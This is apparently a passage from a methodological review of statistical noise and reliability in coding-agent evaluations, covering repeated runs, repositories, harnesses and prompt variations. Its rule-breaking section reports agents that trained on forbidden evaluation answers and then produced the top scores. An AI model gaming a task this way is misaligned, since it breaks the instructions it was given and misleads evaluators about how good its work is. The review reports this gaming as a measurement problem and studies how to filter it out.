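Wang doesn't adjust for related tasks, which can make the noise from the choice of tasks look smaller than it is. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* provides a test through three attempts to improve the small coding agent. In each attempt, several variants and the unchanged agent first ran twice on each of 48 tasks. The best variant was then compared with the unchanged agent on other tasks, with four runs of each. The winners' leads over the unchanged agent were 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points in the first round, and −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10 points on the new tasks.

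Run-to-run noise alone could have produced leads like those in the first round. In that round, the difference between two identical agents had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the best of five variants identical to the original would on average score 2.4 points above it. Picking the top scorer from several noisy results exaggerates its advantage, and running the best variant again on fresh tasks is one way to measure the exaggeration.

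The third winner led by 4.10 points on new tasks, 2.9 times the 1.44-point standard deviation from run-to-run noise, so the two agents very probably do differ on those 128 tasks. But when the author treated the 19 repositories as the independent units, the one-sided p-value was 0.04, above the threshold of 0.025 set in advance. That p-value corresponds to a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, which unlimited runs would reduce only to about 1.8.

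These figures are consistent with both Wang's finding and the warning about related tasks. With one run per task, run-to-run noise would have been about 2.9 points, making it the larger source of error. Four runs cut that noise in half, and the choice of tasks and repositories then contributed more error. The evaluator would have needed new repositories to reduce the error much further.

### When more tasks don't help

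According to Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, adding tasks also has limits. They asked whether a ranking of models would stay the same with other tasks and harnesses. They analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models (counting a model at two reasoning-effort settings as two). They also analysed a smaller collection of results.

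They measure this by reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. It lies between 0 and 1. For a ranking of models, the formula is

reliability = *V* / [*V* + *T* / *N* + *H* / *K* + *E* / (*NK*)]

Here *V* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *N* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of harnesses. *T* measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, *H* measures the same from harness to harness, and *E* is everything else. Adding tasks reduces *T*/*N* and *E*/(*NK*) but not *H*/*K*, so the number of harnesses sets a limit here, as the number of repositories did earlier.

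Across the nine benchmarks, estimated reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed model-harness pairs, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone. Unlimited additional tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, they would raise it from 0.148 to 0.153.

The experiments include many runs but provide little evidence about harnesses, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models appear in 14 combinations of model and harness, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, at most two of 24 models did. Estimates of *H* from such data depend strongly on the prior and are very uncertain. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for the agreement between two harnesses' rankings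 is 0.004 to 0.577. The formula implies that tasks alone can't settle a claim about models whenever *H* is above zero, but the sizes of the reported limits are much less certain.

Bjarnason and colleagues provide an independent check because they ran every model in both harnesses, with 5,000 runs for each combination at a given temperature. At the default temperatures, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent (63.5% to 31.4%) but by only half a point in R2E-Gym (34.9% to 34.4%). DeepSWE-preview had been trained in R2E-Gym, which may explain part of the difference between the two leads. More runs or tasks would measure each lead more precisely, but they wouldn't remove that difference. An evaluator who used only one harness could have reported either lead with a narrow interval.

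A reliability above 0.9 for model–harness pairs is compatible with the 12 unresolved pairs of neighbours in the LeetCode ranking, because reliability depends on how far apart the competitors are. The 16 LeetCode scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points, while the standard error of each score for new problems is less than 5. Applied to these percentages, the same definition gives that ranking a reliability above 0.9 too. The ranking easily separates the best models from the worst, but its high reliability doesn't guarantee that it can separate second place from third.

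Hardy and colleagues can't say how much repeated runs would help, because their data rarely include more than one run of the same task with the same model and harness. *E* therefore combines run-to-run noise with other variation. The repeated-run experiments suggest that this noise is considerable for a single task. But in a ranking of models it is divided by the number of tasks and harnesses, so repeats, like extra tasks, can't make up for a shortage of harnesses.

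Adding different kinds of tasks can improve reliability even when adding more of the same kind can't. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for a claim about agentic work in general, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of evaluations costs more than $47,000, and they project that a balanced selection of tasks would have comparable reliability for about $19,000. Using around 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

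They also compared their estimates of overall model ability with rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the nine scores. Three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, but the correlation also rose from 0.57 to 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, which had 20 models. The projected savings apply only to claims about as broad a range of tasks as the benchmarks cover. A team choosing an agent to fix bugs in Python projects would learn more from additional Python projects than from web-browsing or customer-service tasks.

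## One task run many times

Most of the experiments above covered many tasks and ran each a few times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka instead devoted 584 runs to a single task. They wanted to know what run-to-run variation means for a team using an agent on its own problem.

### The task and the hidden holdout

The agent starts with a working script that trains a model to predict whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The model uses eight facts about each flight, such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. The agent edits the script to improve the predictions. It can train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check its progress on an evaluation set of 100,000 flights from 2006. After the run, the researchers score the final script on a holdout set of one million other 2006 flights that no agent sees.

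The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random late flight above a random on-time one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and the starting script scores 0.7148.

The first round of 116 runs paired six harnesses with several models, usually running each pairing three times. The main round used three of these harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The last round used a larger model, GLM-5.3, with the same three harnesses for another 156 runs.

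In the last two rounds, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the data, instructions, harness versions, machine type and number of simultaneous runs the same. Each run could use up to 18,000 seconds of processor time and 40 counted experiments. Nothing carried over from one run to another, and each run's "seed" was only a label. They couldn't control the servers that hosted the models, so the variation they measured includes any changes to those servers.

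Scoring added little noise. With a million flights, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.0005, and retraining the same script changed its score by about 0.0002. The scores differed because the agents wrote different scripts.

### Runs varied more than pairings

Among runs that followed the task's rules, the median pairing had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. The standard deviation of those averages, which is more directly comparable to the run-to-run figure, was 0.0036. The choice of pairing accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores.

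The six pairings do differ, because their averages span more than the 0.004 or so that would be typical if all were equally good. But a few runs of each are a poor guide to which is better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every set of three runs from one pairing with every set of three from another on the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Even for the two pairings furthest apart in these comparisons, with a gap of 0.0053, the weaker one would still come out ahead about one time in seven with ten runs of each.

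The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 16 × (standard deviation / gap)² runs per arm. This is, with a rounded constant, the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues applied to whole sweeps of SWE-bench Verified. It gives 39 runs per arm for the widest gap between harnesses on GLM-5.3 and 113 for the widest on GLM-5.3 Flash. The experiment had 52 runs per arm, so it had only about an even chance of detecting a gap as small as the one on GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the results, so the true gaps are probably smaller and the required numbers of runs larger.

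Three runs can be enough when the difference is very large. In the first round, runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost an average of $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code at list prices, and the cheapest Claude Code run cost about 11 times as much as the most expensive pi run. Most of the gap came from prompt caching, which lowers the price of text the server has already processed. The cache covered 97% to 98% of pi's input but at most 11% of Claude Code's. With two other models, it covered at least 73% of Claude Code's input, so the high cost was specific to Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

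### What the larger model added

GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash, with a 95% interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than one run-to-run standard deviation. If a team ran each model once, the smaller Flash model would score higher 28% of the time.

The gain was 0.0152 in pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. Pi's gain exceeded the other two by 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors, and both differences remained significant after a correction for three comparisons. However, the researchers had not planned to test this. They noticed in the main round that pi had gained most from a change of model, and the two rounds share the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs, on which pi had the lowest average. If that average was low by chance, it would exaggerate pi's gain in both rounds.

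The two models also ran a day apart, so any change on the servers between those days would look like an effect of the model, as in Hurlbert's aquarium example. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found no drift within the GLM-5.3 runs, and the first round, in which both models ran on the same day, gave a similar gain of 0.0075. That figure is based on only eight runs of one model and nine of the other, but it makes a server change an unlikely explanation.

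### Rule-breaking and repeated attempts

The rules forbade training on the answers in the evaluation set and computing a prediction from the other flights in the batch. Ten of the 312 runs in the main round broke one of these rules, and seven of those ten outscored every other run. The top score was 0.8293 with the ten runs included and 0.7695 without them. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash produced five of the ten, and leaving them out reduces its average from 0.7427 to 0.7379. The range of the six pairing averages falls only slightly, from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

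None of these runs had access to the holdout. The five that trained on the evaluation set had extra data from the same year as the holdout, so their models may really have been better at predicting that year's flights, but they still weren't what the instructions asked for. Only about 3% of runs broke a rule, but a team that picked the top scorer from ten random runs would get one that broke a rule at least 20% of the time.

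The researchers therefore studied a policy that rejects rule-breaking attempts first and then keeps the one with the best score on the evaluation set. They calculated the holdout scores it would have produced from the runs they already had:

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
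| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

With GLM-5.3 Flash, making three attempts instead of one raised the median by 0.0081 to 0.7473, close to the 0.7482 median for one attempt with the larger GLM-5.3. The three attempts cost about a fifth as much at list prices, not counting cache discounts or the work of checking the code. Repetition mainly protects against a poor result, since the 5th percentile rose far more than the 95th.

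The policy works well here because the evaluation and holdout scores ranked the runs within a pairing almost identically. A team with a weaker test would more often keep the wrong attempt.

### Fifty-two units or one

Each arm has 52 independent units, or slightly fewer after the exclusions, for the claim that one pairing does better than another on this task. Every run used the same flights, starting script and goal, so the counting procedure described earlier gives only one unit for the broader claim that the pairing does better on tasks of this kind.

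On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi led OpenCode by 0.0053 with a standard error of 0.0022, which is fairly good evidence of a lead on this task. Suppose, for illustration, that pi's lead varies across prediction tasks with a standard deviation of 0.01. If 0.0053 is used to estimate the average lead across those tasks, its standard error is then about 0.0102. Unlimited runs of this one task would reduce that only to 0.01. The assumed standard deviation can't be checked with 52 runs of one task.

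Testing more models and prompts on one task doesn't help with this either. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave language models a five-step analysis of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They made 480 attempts, ten for each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, but only 42 combinations were distinct because one of the six models didn't allow a choice of temperature. The estimated relationship varied in size and sign, though in most attempts it was not statistically significant, which matched a human analyst's result. Cui and Alexander write that they don't know how far the findings extend to other tasks, fields or kinds of data.

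Run-to-run variation can change from one question to the next. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund and asked each the same six questions about yearly trends. The middle half of the answers spanned 0.43 percentage points a year for the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 10.69 percentage points a year for trading volume. The instructions defined the price gap exactly but let the agents decide how to measure volume. So the 0.0107 from the airline task is a poor basis for planning the number of runs on another task, even one with similar data.

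Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka expect the same phenomena to appear in other tasks but warn that the sizes may differ. They write that they can't judge from their study whether designs with many tasks and few attempts adequately serve their intended purpose. They also note that they looked for two kinds of rule-breaking and could have missed others.

### The same scripts on later flights

The researchers then took all 464 scripts that had received a score in the last two rounds, retrained them on the same 2005 data, and tested them on one million flights from 2007 instead.

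| Result | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting script | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Rule-following runs below the starting script | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Median run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Range of the six pairing averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| Gain from the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

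The agents tuned their scripts on flights from 2006, and only a third of their improvement carried over to later flights. The starting script did slightly better on the later flights than on the 2006 holdout, so the later flights weren't harder to predict in general. Much of the agents' gain was specific to 2006, but the researchers did not test why.

With 446 runs, the standard error of the 2006 gain is about 0.0005, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.027 to 0.029. The 2007 gain is far outside that interval. The interval is correct for flights from 2006, but it doesn't account for variation between years, because every score used to compute it came from 2006.

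The direction of the main findings held up better than their size. Scores still varied more between runs than between pairings, and the larger model still led by 3.8 standard errors. But pi's gain from the larger model no longer clearly exceeded OpenCode's, as the difference fell from 3.3 standard errors to 1.3. Within a pairing, the 2006 and 2007 scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38, so the best script for one year was often not the best for the next.

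The researchers rescored the agents' existing scripts on the 2007 data. This test adds a second year but not a second task, because no agent worked on those data. The second year was enough to reveal a large difference, but not to estimate how much results vary across years.

### Uses of intensive replication

Running one task many times can show how the outcomes are distributed, which an average may hide. When Gao and Xiao asked about trading volume, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers are defensible, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The 150 answers average to growth of about 1.8%, which describes neither group. A few runs could easily miss the split. Among agents using the model Opus 4.6, 80% chose dollars, so three of them would all choose the same measure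 about half the time.

When everything else is fixed, researchers can also look for what distinguishes good runs from bad ones. In the airline study, runs that used more processor time tended to score higher than others of the same pairing, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This doesn't prove that making an agent compute for longer would help, since an agent may continue because its search is already going well.

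Repeated runs are also needed to choose a retry policy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, includes five runs of each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A user who can check several attempts would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied most between runs of the same task, yet its total score was the most stable because the variation averaged out across the benchmark. That averaging doesn't help a team with one task, so a stable benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent will be consistent on the team's own work.

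Intensive replication suits a team with a recurring task, such as retraining the same prediction model every month, because the team cares about that task rather than a wider population of tasks. Given the 2007 result, the team should still test its chosen script on newer data. It should also measure the outcome it needs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka imagine a team that can review 5,000 of a million cases a month, when 1% of all cases are positive. A model with an AUC of 0.7695 would catch 562 positive cases, fewer than the 603 caught by a model with an AUC of 0.7471.

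Psychologists have long debated designs of this kind. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend experiments that study a few people intensively, arguing that larger samples don't fix weak measurement, weak theories or poor experimental control. But they treat each person as a replication. *When Average is Over* describes perception researchers who first analyse their own results and then test other people one at a time, so that each new participant repeats the experiment. The equivalent in a coding evaluation would be a new task, but the airline study uses only one. Relying on a single case is probably riskier with coding tasks than in basic perception, where people tend to be alike. Zhou and colleagues found ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming problems, which means that success rates differ greatly from one problem to the next.

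The 312 runs of the main round could instead have covered 13 tasks, with every pairing running each task four times. This would have required building 12 more tasks and given the researchers 13 units for a claim about such tasks. But with only four runs of each task per pairing, they could hardly have measured how much a pairing's results vary on any one task, or what a team would gain from a fifth or tenth attempt.

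## Differences between repositories, prompts and harnesses

An evaluator can estimate how much results vary between tasks by adding more tasks. But the tasks in most coding evaluations come from a few repositories, and every run uses the same prompt, harness and type of machine. How much this limits the conclusions depends on how much results change with the repository, prompt, harness and machine, which several researchers have tried to measure.

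### One agent in 22 repositories

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, by Nguyen Minh Thang, reports 1,600 runs of the unmodified version of the small coding agent discussed earlier, on 248 tasks from 22 Python repositories. The agent succeeded in 323 runs (20.2%). Its success rate ranged from 53% in one repository with six tasks to zero in three repositories with seven tasks in total. In the 13 repositories with at least ten tasks, it ranged from 7% to 34%.

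Nguyen calls this wider pattern firm, but the 95% intervals support it less strongly than they appear to, because they treat runs as independent. Nguyen warns that this makes them too narrow where a few tasks have many runs each. Among the 13 repositories, the one with the lowest rate has an interval of 3% to 16%, based on 70 runs of only ten tasks. The one with the highest rate has an interval of 25% to 43%, based on 98 runs of 15 tasks.

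Chance differences between tasks could explain the whole range. The agent fails most tasks every time and solves a few every time, so its success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 34 points. Even if all repositories were equally hard, an average over 16 or 17 tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points. The highest and lowest of 13 such averages would typically be about 28 points apart, and the observed gap is 27. A rough analysis of variance over all 22 repositories puts *A*, the variance between repositories, at zero to about 8% of the total.

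A second set of tasks gives a better test. Nguyen ran the same agent on 231 other tasks for the prompt experiment described below, and five repositories supplied at least 20 tasks to that set:

| Repository | First set: tasks | Success rate | Second set: tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| packaging | 24 | 28% | 65 | 25% |
| pydantic-settings | 24 | 17% | 48 | 14% |
| tomlkit | 17 | 21% | 35 | 22% |
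| more-itertools | 20 | 16% | 23 | 42% |
| click | 23 | 10% | 22 | 15% |

Four of the five rates moved by 5 points or less, but the rate for more-itertools rose from 16% to 42% with no change to the agent. Across the nine repositories with at least six tasks in both sets, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.57. This suggests that some repositories are harder than others for this agent, but the correlation is not significant at the 5% level, which would require 0.67 with nine repositories. Taken at face value, the correlation implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between repositories. That is roughly 4% of the total variance, compared with 20% in the invented example earlier.

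All these repositories are public Python libraries, so they probably differ less from each other than from a company's main product. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews research and engineering practice for organisations whose code spans many repositories and several languages. Jarmak calls transfer from a public single-repository benchmark to that setting "an assumption to test rather than a default".

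### The effective number of repositories

Even a small *A* matters if a benchmark takes most of its tasks from one repository. The earlier formula divided *A* by the number of repositories, *G*, because each supplied the same number of tasks. When the shares differ, the contribution to the variance is *A* times the sum of the squared shares. A benchmark therefore has an effective number of repositories:

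effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

The effective number of repositories is 12 when 12 repositories supply equal shares of the tasks, and close to 1 when one of them supplies nearly all the tasks.

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500. Reportedly, 231 of those 500 come from Django. If that count is right, the effective number of repositories in the subset can't exceed 4.2, even if the other 269 tasks were spread evenly over the other 11 repositories. With the counts usually given for those 11, it is about 3.9.

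Nguyen's tasks come from Berth, a newer collection covering 24 repositories. The 248 tasks in the first set have an effective number of 15.3, because no repository supplies more than a tenth of them. The 231 tasks in the second set have an effective number of 5.9, because three of the 15 repositories supply 64% of them. Two evaluations can therefore use the same collection but provide very different amounts of evidence about other repositories. The experiments left 100 tasks in the collection unused. Of these, 68 come from one repository, and the effective number for all 100 is less than 2.

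If the standard deviation of 8 points between repositories also applied to SWE-bench Verified, the choice of repositories would contribute a standard error of about 4 points to a claim about similar Python projects. For an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks, the choice of tasks within repositories would contribute only about 1.4 points. Running all 500 tasks again would not reduce either figure, but spreading 500 tasks across repositories as in Nguyen's first set would cut the repository contribution to about 2 points. For a claim about Django issues alone, the 231 Django tasks are a large sample, and the other repositories don't matter.

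### A pass rule with repositories as clusters

Nguyen wanted to know whether changes to the agent would help in repositories where nobody had tried them. Before running any candidate on the test tasks, Nguyen fixed a rule for accepting one. The candidate and the unmodified agent each run four times on every task, and the candidate passes only if:

1. its average gain is at least 3.45 points, which equals two tasks on the 58-task leaderboard of the competition the agent was built for;
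2. the one-sided p-value is at most 0.025 in the wild cluster bootstrap described earlier, with one random sign per repository;
3. at least three repositories gain, and the average gain stays positive after removing any one repository;
4. it takes at most 1.2 times as long as the unmodified agent and causes no more infrastructure errors;
5. no repository loses the equivalent of two whole tasks.

Nguyen simulated the rule to find out how often it would pass different kinds of candidates. The small panel had 72 tasks in 18 repositories, and the large one had 200 tasks in 20 repositories.

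| Simulated candidate | Passes on small panel | Passes on large panel |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.2% to 1.9% | 0% to 0.5% |
| No average effect, but breaks 20% of repositories | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| No effect, and the analyst drops the worst tasks after seeing results | 32% | 41% |
| Gain of 5.2 points, spread evenly | about 60% | about 90% |
| Gain in only four repositories | 16% | 25% |

A useless candidate rarely passes, because it would have to meet several conditions at once by luck. The second row is above 2.5% because the test assumes symmetry, and that assumption fails when a candidate helps slightly in most repositories but does great harm in a few. If a panel contains few of the repositories it harms, the rest show a small, steady gain that looks convincing.

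The third row shows why it is important to fix the list of tasks in advance. Dropping bad results creates a false gain, and a larger panel makes this worse by measuring the false gain more precisely. The last row shows that the rule can also miss real gains. An agent that improves a lot in four repositories would usually fail the rule, which is reasonable for a claim about repositories in general but would disappoint a team that works in one of those four.

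### Three candidates on new tasks

Nguyen applied the rule to the three candidates that had led their first rounds, and none passed. The first had a changed prompt, the second a different way of editing files, and the third an extra agent to help with one step.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and repositories | 72 in 18 | 128 in 19 | the same 128 in 19 |
| Successful runs, unmodified agent | 63 of 288 | 103 of 512 | 97 of 512 |
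| Successful runs, candidate | 62 of 288 | 101 of 512 | 118 of 512 |
| Repositories that gained | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Repositories that lost | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

All five variants in the first candidate's first round beat the unmodified agent, but they were all compared with the same set of baseline runs, so their wins were weaker evidence for the candidate's lead than they first appeared. If all six agents were equally good, the unmodified one would come last about one time in six, whereas five independent comparisons would all favour the variants only one time in 32. The unmodified agent's 19 successes in that round were also its lowest total in three sessions on those tasks, so its low score probably inflated all five leads.

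The third candidate met every condition that Nguyen had registered for it except the p-value. Its average gain was 4.1 points, and it stayed at 2.9 or more when any one repository was removed. However, the three repositories with the largest gains had 27 of the 128 tasks but accounted for the equivalent of 4.25 tasks of the net gain of 5.25. On the other 101 tasks, the gain averaged about 1 point. Choosing these three after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but one would expect this pattern if the extra agent helped only in certain projects, or if a few repositories had produced the gain by chance.

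The failure is weak evidence against the third candidate, because Nguyen had estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time. The evidence in favour is also weaker than the p-value suggests. This was the third test of its kind, and correcting for three tests would lower the threshold from 0.025 to about 0.008. The test also reused the 128 tasks from the second candidate's test, and Nguyen built the third candidate after learning how the second had done on them. A further test would need tasks from repositories that none of the candidates had been run on.

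### Four changes to the prompt

Nguyen also tested whether technical differences in the prompt affect the success rate. The same agent ran four times on each of 231 tasks with each of five prompts (a reference prompt and four altered versions), 4,620 runs in total. For each task and repeat, the five versions ran one after another in a balanced order, so that changes in server load would affect them about equally. Nguyen registered the design and analysis before the first run.

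| Change | Requests affected | Change in success rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label tool results with a different role name | 89% | −0.3 | −2.8 to 2.2 |
| Stop summarising long histories | 21% | +0.2 | −2.0 to 2.5 |
| Remove the model's earlier reasoning | 90% | −2.1 | −4.4 to 0.4 |
| Format the conversation with another template | 85% | +0.8 | −1.4 to 2.9 |

The agent succeeded in 23.8% of runs with the reference prompt, and Nguyen detected no difference for any of the four changes. When the intervals are widened to allow for four comparisons, they still include a drop of up to 5.1 points in the success rate from removing the earlier reasoning and a rise of up to 3.5 points from using the other template. Effects of that size would matter to a team choosing between two agents, but the experiment rules out larger ones for this agent on these tasks.

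There is little sign that the changes made some tasks easier and others harder while leaving the average the same. Each comparison has a standard error of about 1.2 points, almost exactly what run-to-run noise alone would produce. Of the 231 tasks, the agent failed 135 in all 20 runs and solved 13 in all 20, regardless of the prompt.

An agent can behave differently even when its success rate is similar. Without its earlier reasoning, the agent took an average of 137 seconds per run instead of 78, and 11.5% of its runs ended unsolved at the five-minute limit, compared with 1.8% for the reference prompt. When Nguyen treated runs that hit the limit as missing for both versions, the estimated loss shrank from 2.1 points to 1.3, so the effect of removing the reasoning may depend on the time limit. With no summarising, 12% of runs ended unsolved because the prompt had grown too long for the server,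 yet the number of successes was about the same.

None of the four changes reworded the instructions. The closest evidence on wording comes from the first candidate's first round, in which four agents with changed prompts each succeeded in 22 to 25 of 96 runs, compared with 19 for the original. The best of them was no longer ahead of the original on new tasks.

### Why other studies find larger prompt effects

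Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach a very different conclusion about language models that answer questions. They altered questions from existing benchmarks without changing the correct answer, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or a persona. They then divided each model's variance into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total for most of the models with public weights and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

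Each model answered each version only once, so the second part also includes run-to-run noise. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. This bound can be loose. In Nguyen's experiment, run-to-run variance was about a third of the total. An evaluator who gave that agent many harmless variants of each prompt and ran each variant once would attribute about a third of the variance to differences between the variants, even if those differences had no effect.

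Some changes consistently lowered scores, so the noise doesn't explain everything. The most damaging change to individual words or their spacing reduced accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Taking the worst of several changes exaggerates these figures somewhat. By the same measure, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but by 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

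*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found small prompt effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. The 2.7% isn't comparable with Romanou's percentage, which describes single answers rather than an average over many questions and prompts.

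Messing had excluded a fifth wording because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. The estimated effect of prompts on this test therefore depends mainly on whether that wording belongs to the population being studied. Excluding it is sound if the claim is about prompts that ask for the same format, but a claim about prompts that hurried users write might have to cover it.

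The share of variance due to the prompt also depends on the outcome measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave ten prompts to 12 models and scored roughly 12,000 responses for originality and fluency. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance, the model for 41% and variation among repeated responses from the same model to the same prompt for 11%. For fluency, the model accounted for 51% and variation among repeated responses for 34%, leaving about 15% for the prompt and its interaction with the model.

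These results show that prompts can have large effects, but not how large the effects are for coding agents. The models in these three studies answered directly and couldn't run tests or reread a file to correct a misunderstanding. Nguyen's null result covers only one small model and four technical changes. A useful experiment would have several people independently write a bug report for each of many tasks, then run the agent several times on each version.

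### Changing the harness

Evaluations of coding agents provide clearer evidence about harnesses. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, calculated from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harnesses, none of the pairs could be separated.

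The analysis puts the standard deviation of the interaction between model and harness at 3.5 points. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't change the difference between their scores, but this interaction does. When two models are compared in only one harness, it adds a standard error of about 4.9 points to any estimate of how they differ across harnesses. More tasks or runs can't reduce that error, but using six harnesses would reduce it to 2 points.

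On the same figures, moving two models from one harness to another would typically change the lead between them by about 7 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found a much larger change, with a 32-point lead in one harness and a half-point lead in the other. One of those models had been trained in the second harness, so the typical figure may badly understate the effect when a developer has trained a model for a particular harness.

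Not every change to the program around a model matters this much. Nguyen also ran a larger model in six configurations on 70 tasks from four repositories. The configurations ranged from a single agent with the usual tools to a pair of agents in which the one writing code could use only a command line. Each configuration solved between 37 and 44 tasks, and no two differed significantly. Results varied between configurations on 25 tasks, but each configuration ran only once per task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the configuration from run-to-run noise. A true difference of several points could easily have gone undetected.

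*ReasonBENCH* (2025) measured several sources of variance at once for systems that solve reasoning problems. The largest were problem difficulty and the interactions between system and benchmark and between system and problem. Shifts in the overall score from one repeat to the next accounted for only about 1% of the variance. Noise on single problems would fall into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the total, so the 1% doesn't mean that two runs of one task usually agree.

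### Operating systems and machines

Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of four models with the same prompts on Linux and Windows. For the same task, several models used Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux, and one switched completely from Python to .NET. The harness gives the model the name of its operating system, and an instruction such as "build a REST API" leaves the choice of language open. A more specific instruction can override the effect.

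Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but the article doesn't report success rates or the number of runs. If a model chose Python in half of its runs on each system, one run on each would give different choices half the time. The article says that operating systems and harnesses produce the widest variance "in our experience", but gives no measurements to check this against.

In another Microsoft evaluation, every run used an account called "azureuser". The evaluators wanted to know which cloud provider an agent would choose without instructions, and it chose Microsoft's own, Azure. They then noticed "azure" in every file path the agent saw, and couldn't tell whether it had influenced the choice. More runs under that account would not have resolved this, because the agent would have seen the same word each time. Microsoft recommends using neutral paths and recording the operating system,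 tool versions and harness version with every result.

The machine can also affect scores, as Anthropic's resource limits did on Terminal-Bench. By contrast, Nguyen's small agent had similar success rates on the same 24 tasks when run on a hosted notebook with four graphics processors (8 of 48 runs) and on a workstation with one (25 of 168). All 33 successes came from the same six tasks, so this comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference.

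### What has been measured for coding agents

The number of versions that researchers compared limits how far each result extends, just as the number of tasks does.

| What varied | Versions compared | Result for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 6 | Model-by-harness standard deviation of 3.5 points |
| Resource limits | 6 | 6 points between tightest and loosest |
| Repository | 22 | Standard deviation of perhaps 8 points, but zero is possible |
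| Technical format of the prompt | 5 | No difference detected, up to about 5 points possible |
| Wording of the instructions | 5 | No lasting gain for the best version |
| Operating system | 2 | Different choices of technology, no success rates |

Changing the harness or resource limits has clearly changed coding agents' success rates. The repository probably affects them too, but the best estimate of its effect comes from one small agent tested on public Python libraries. Researchers have barely measured the effects of instruction wording or the operating system.

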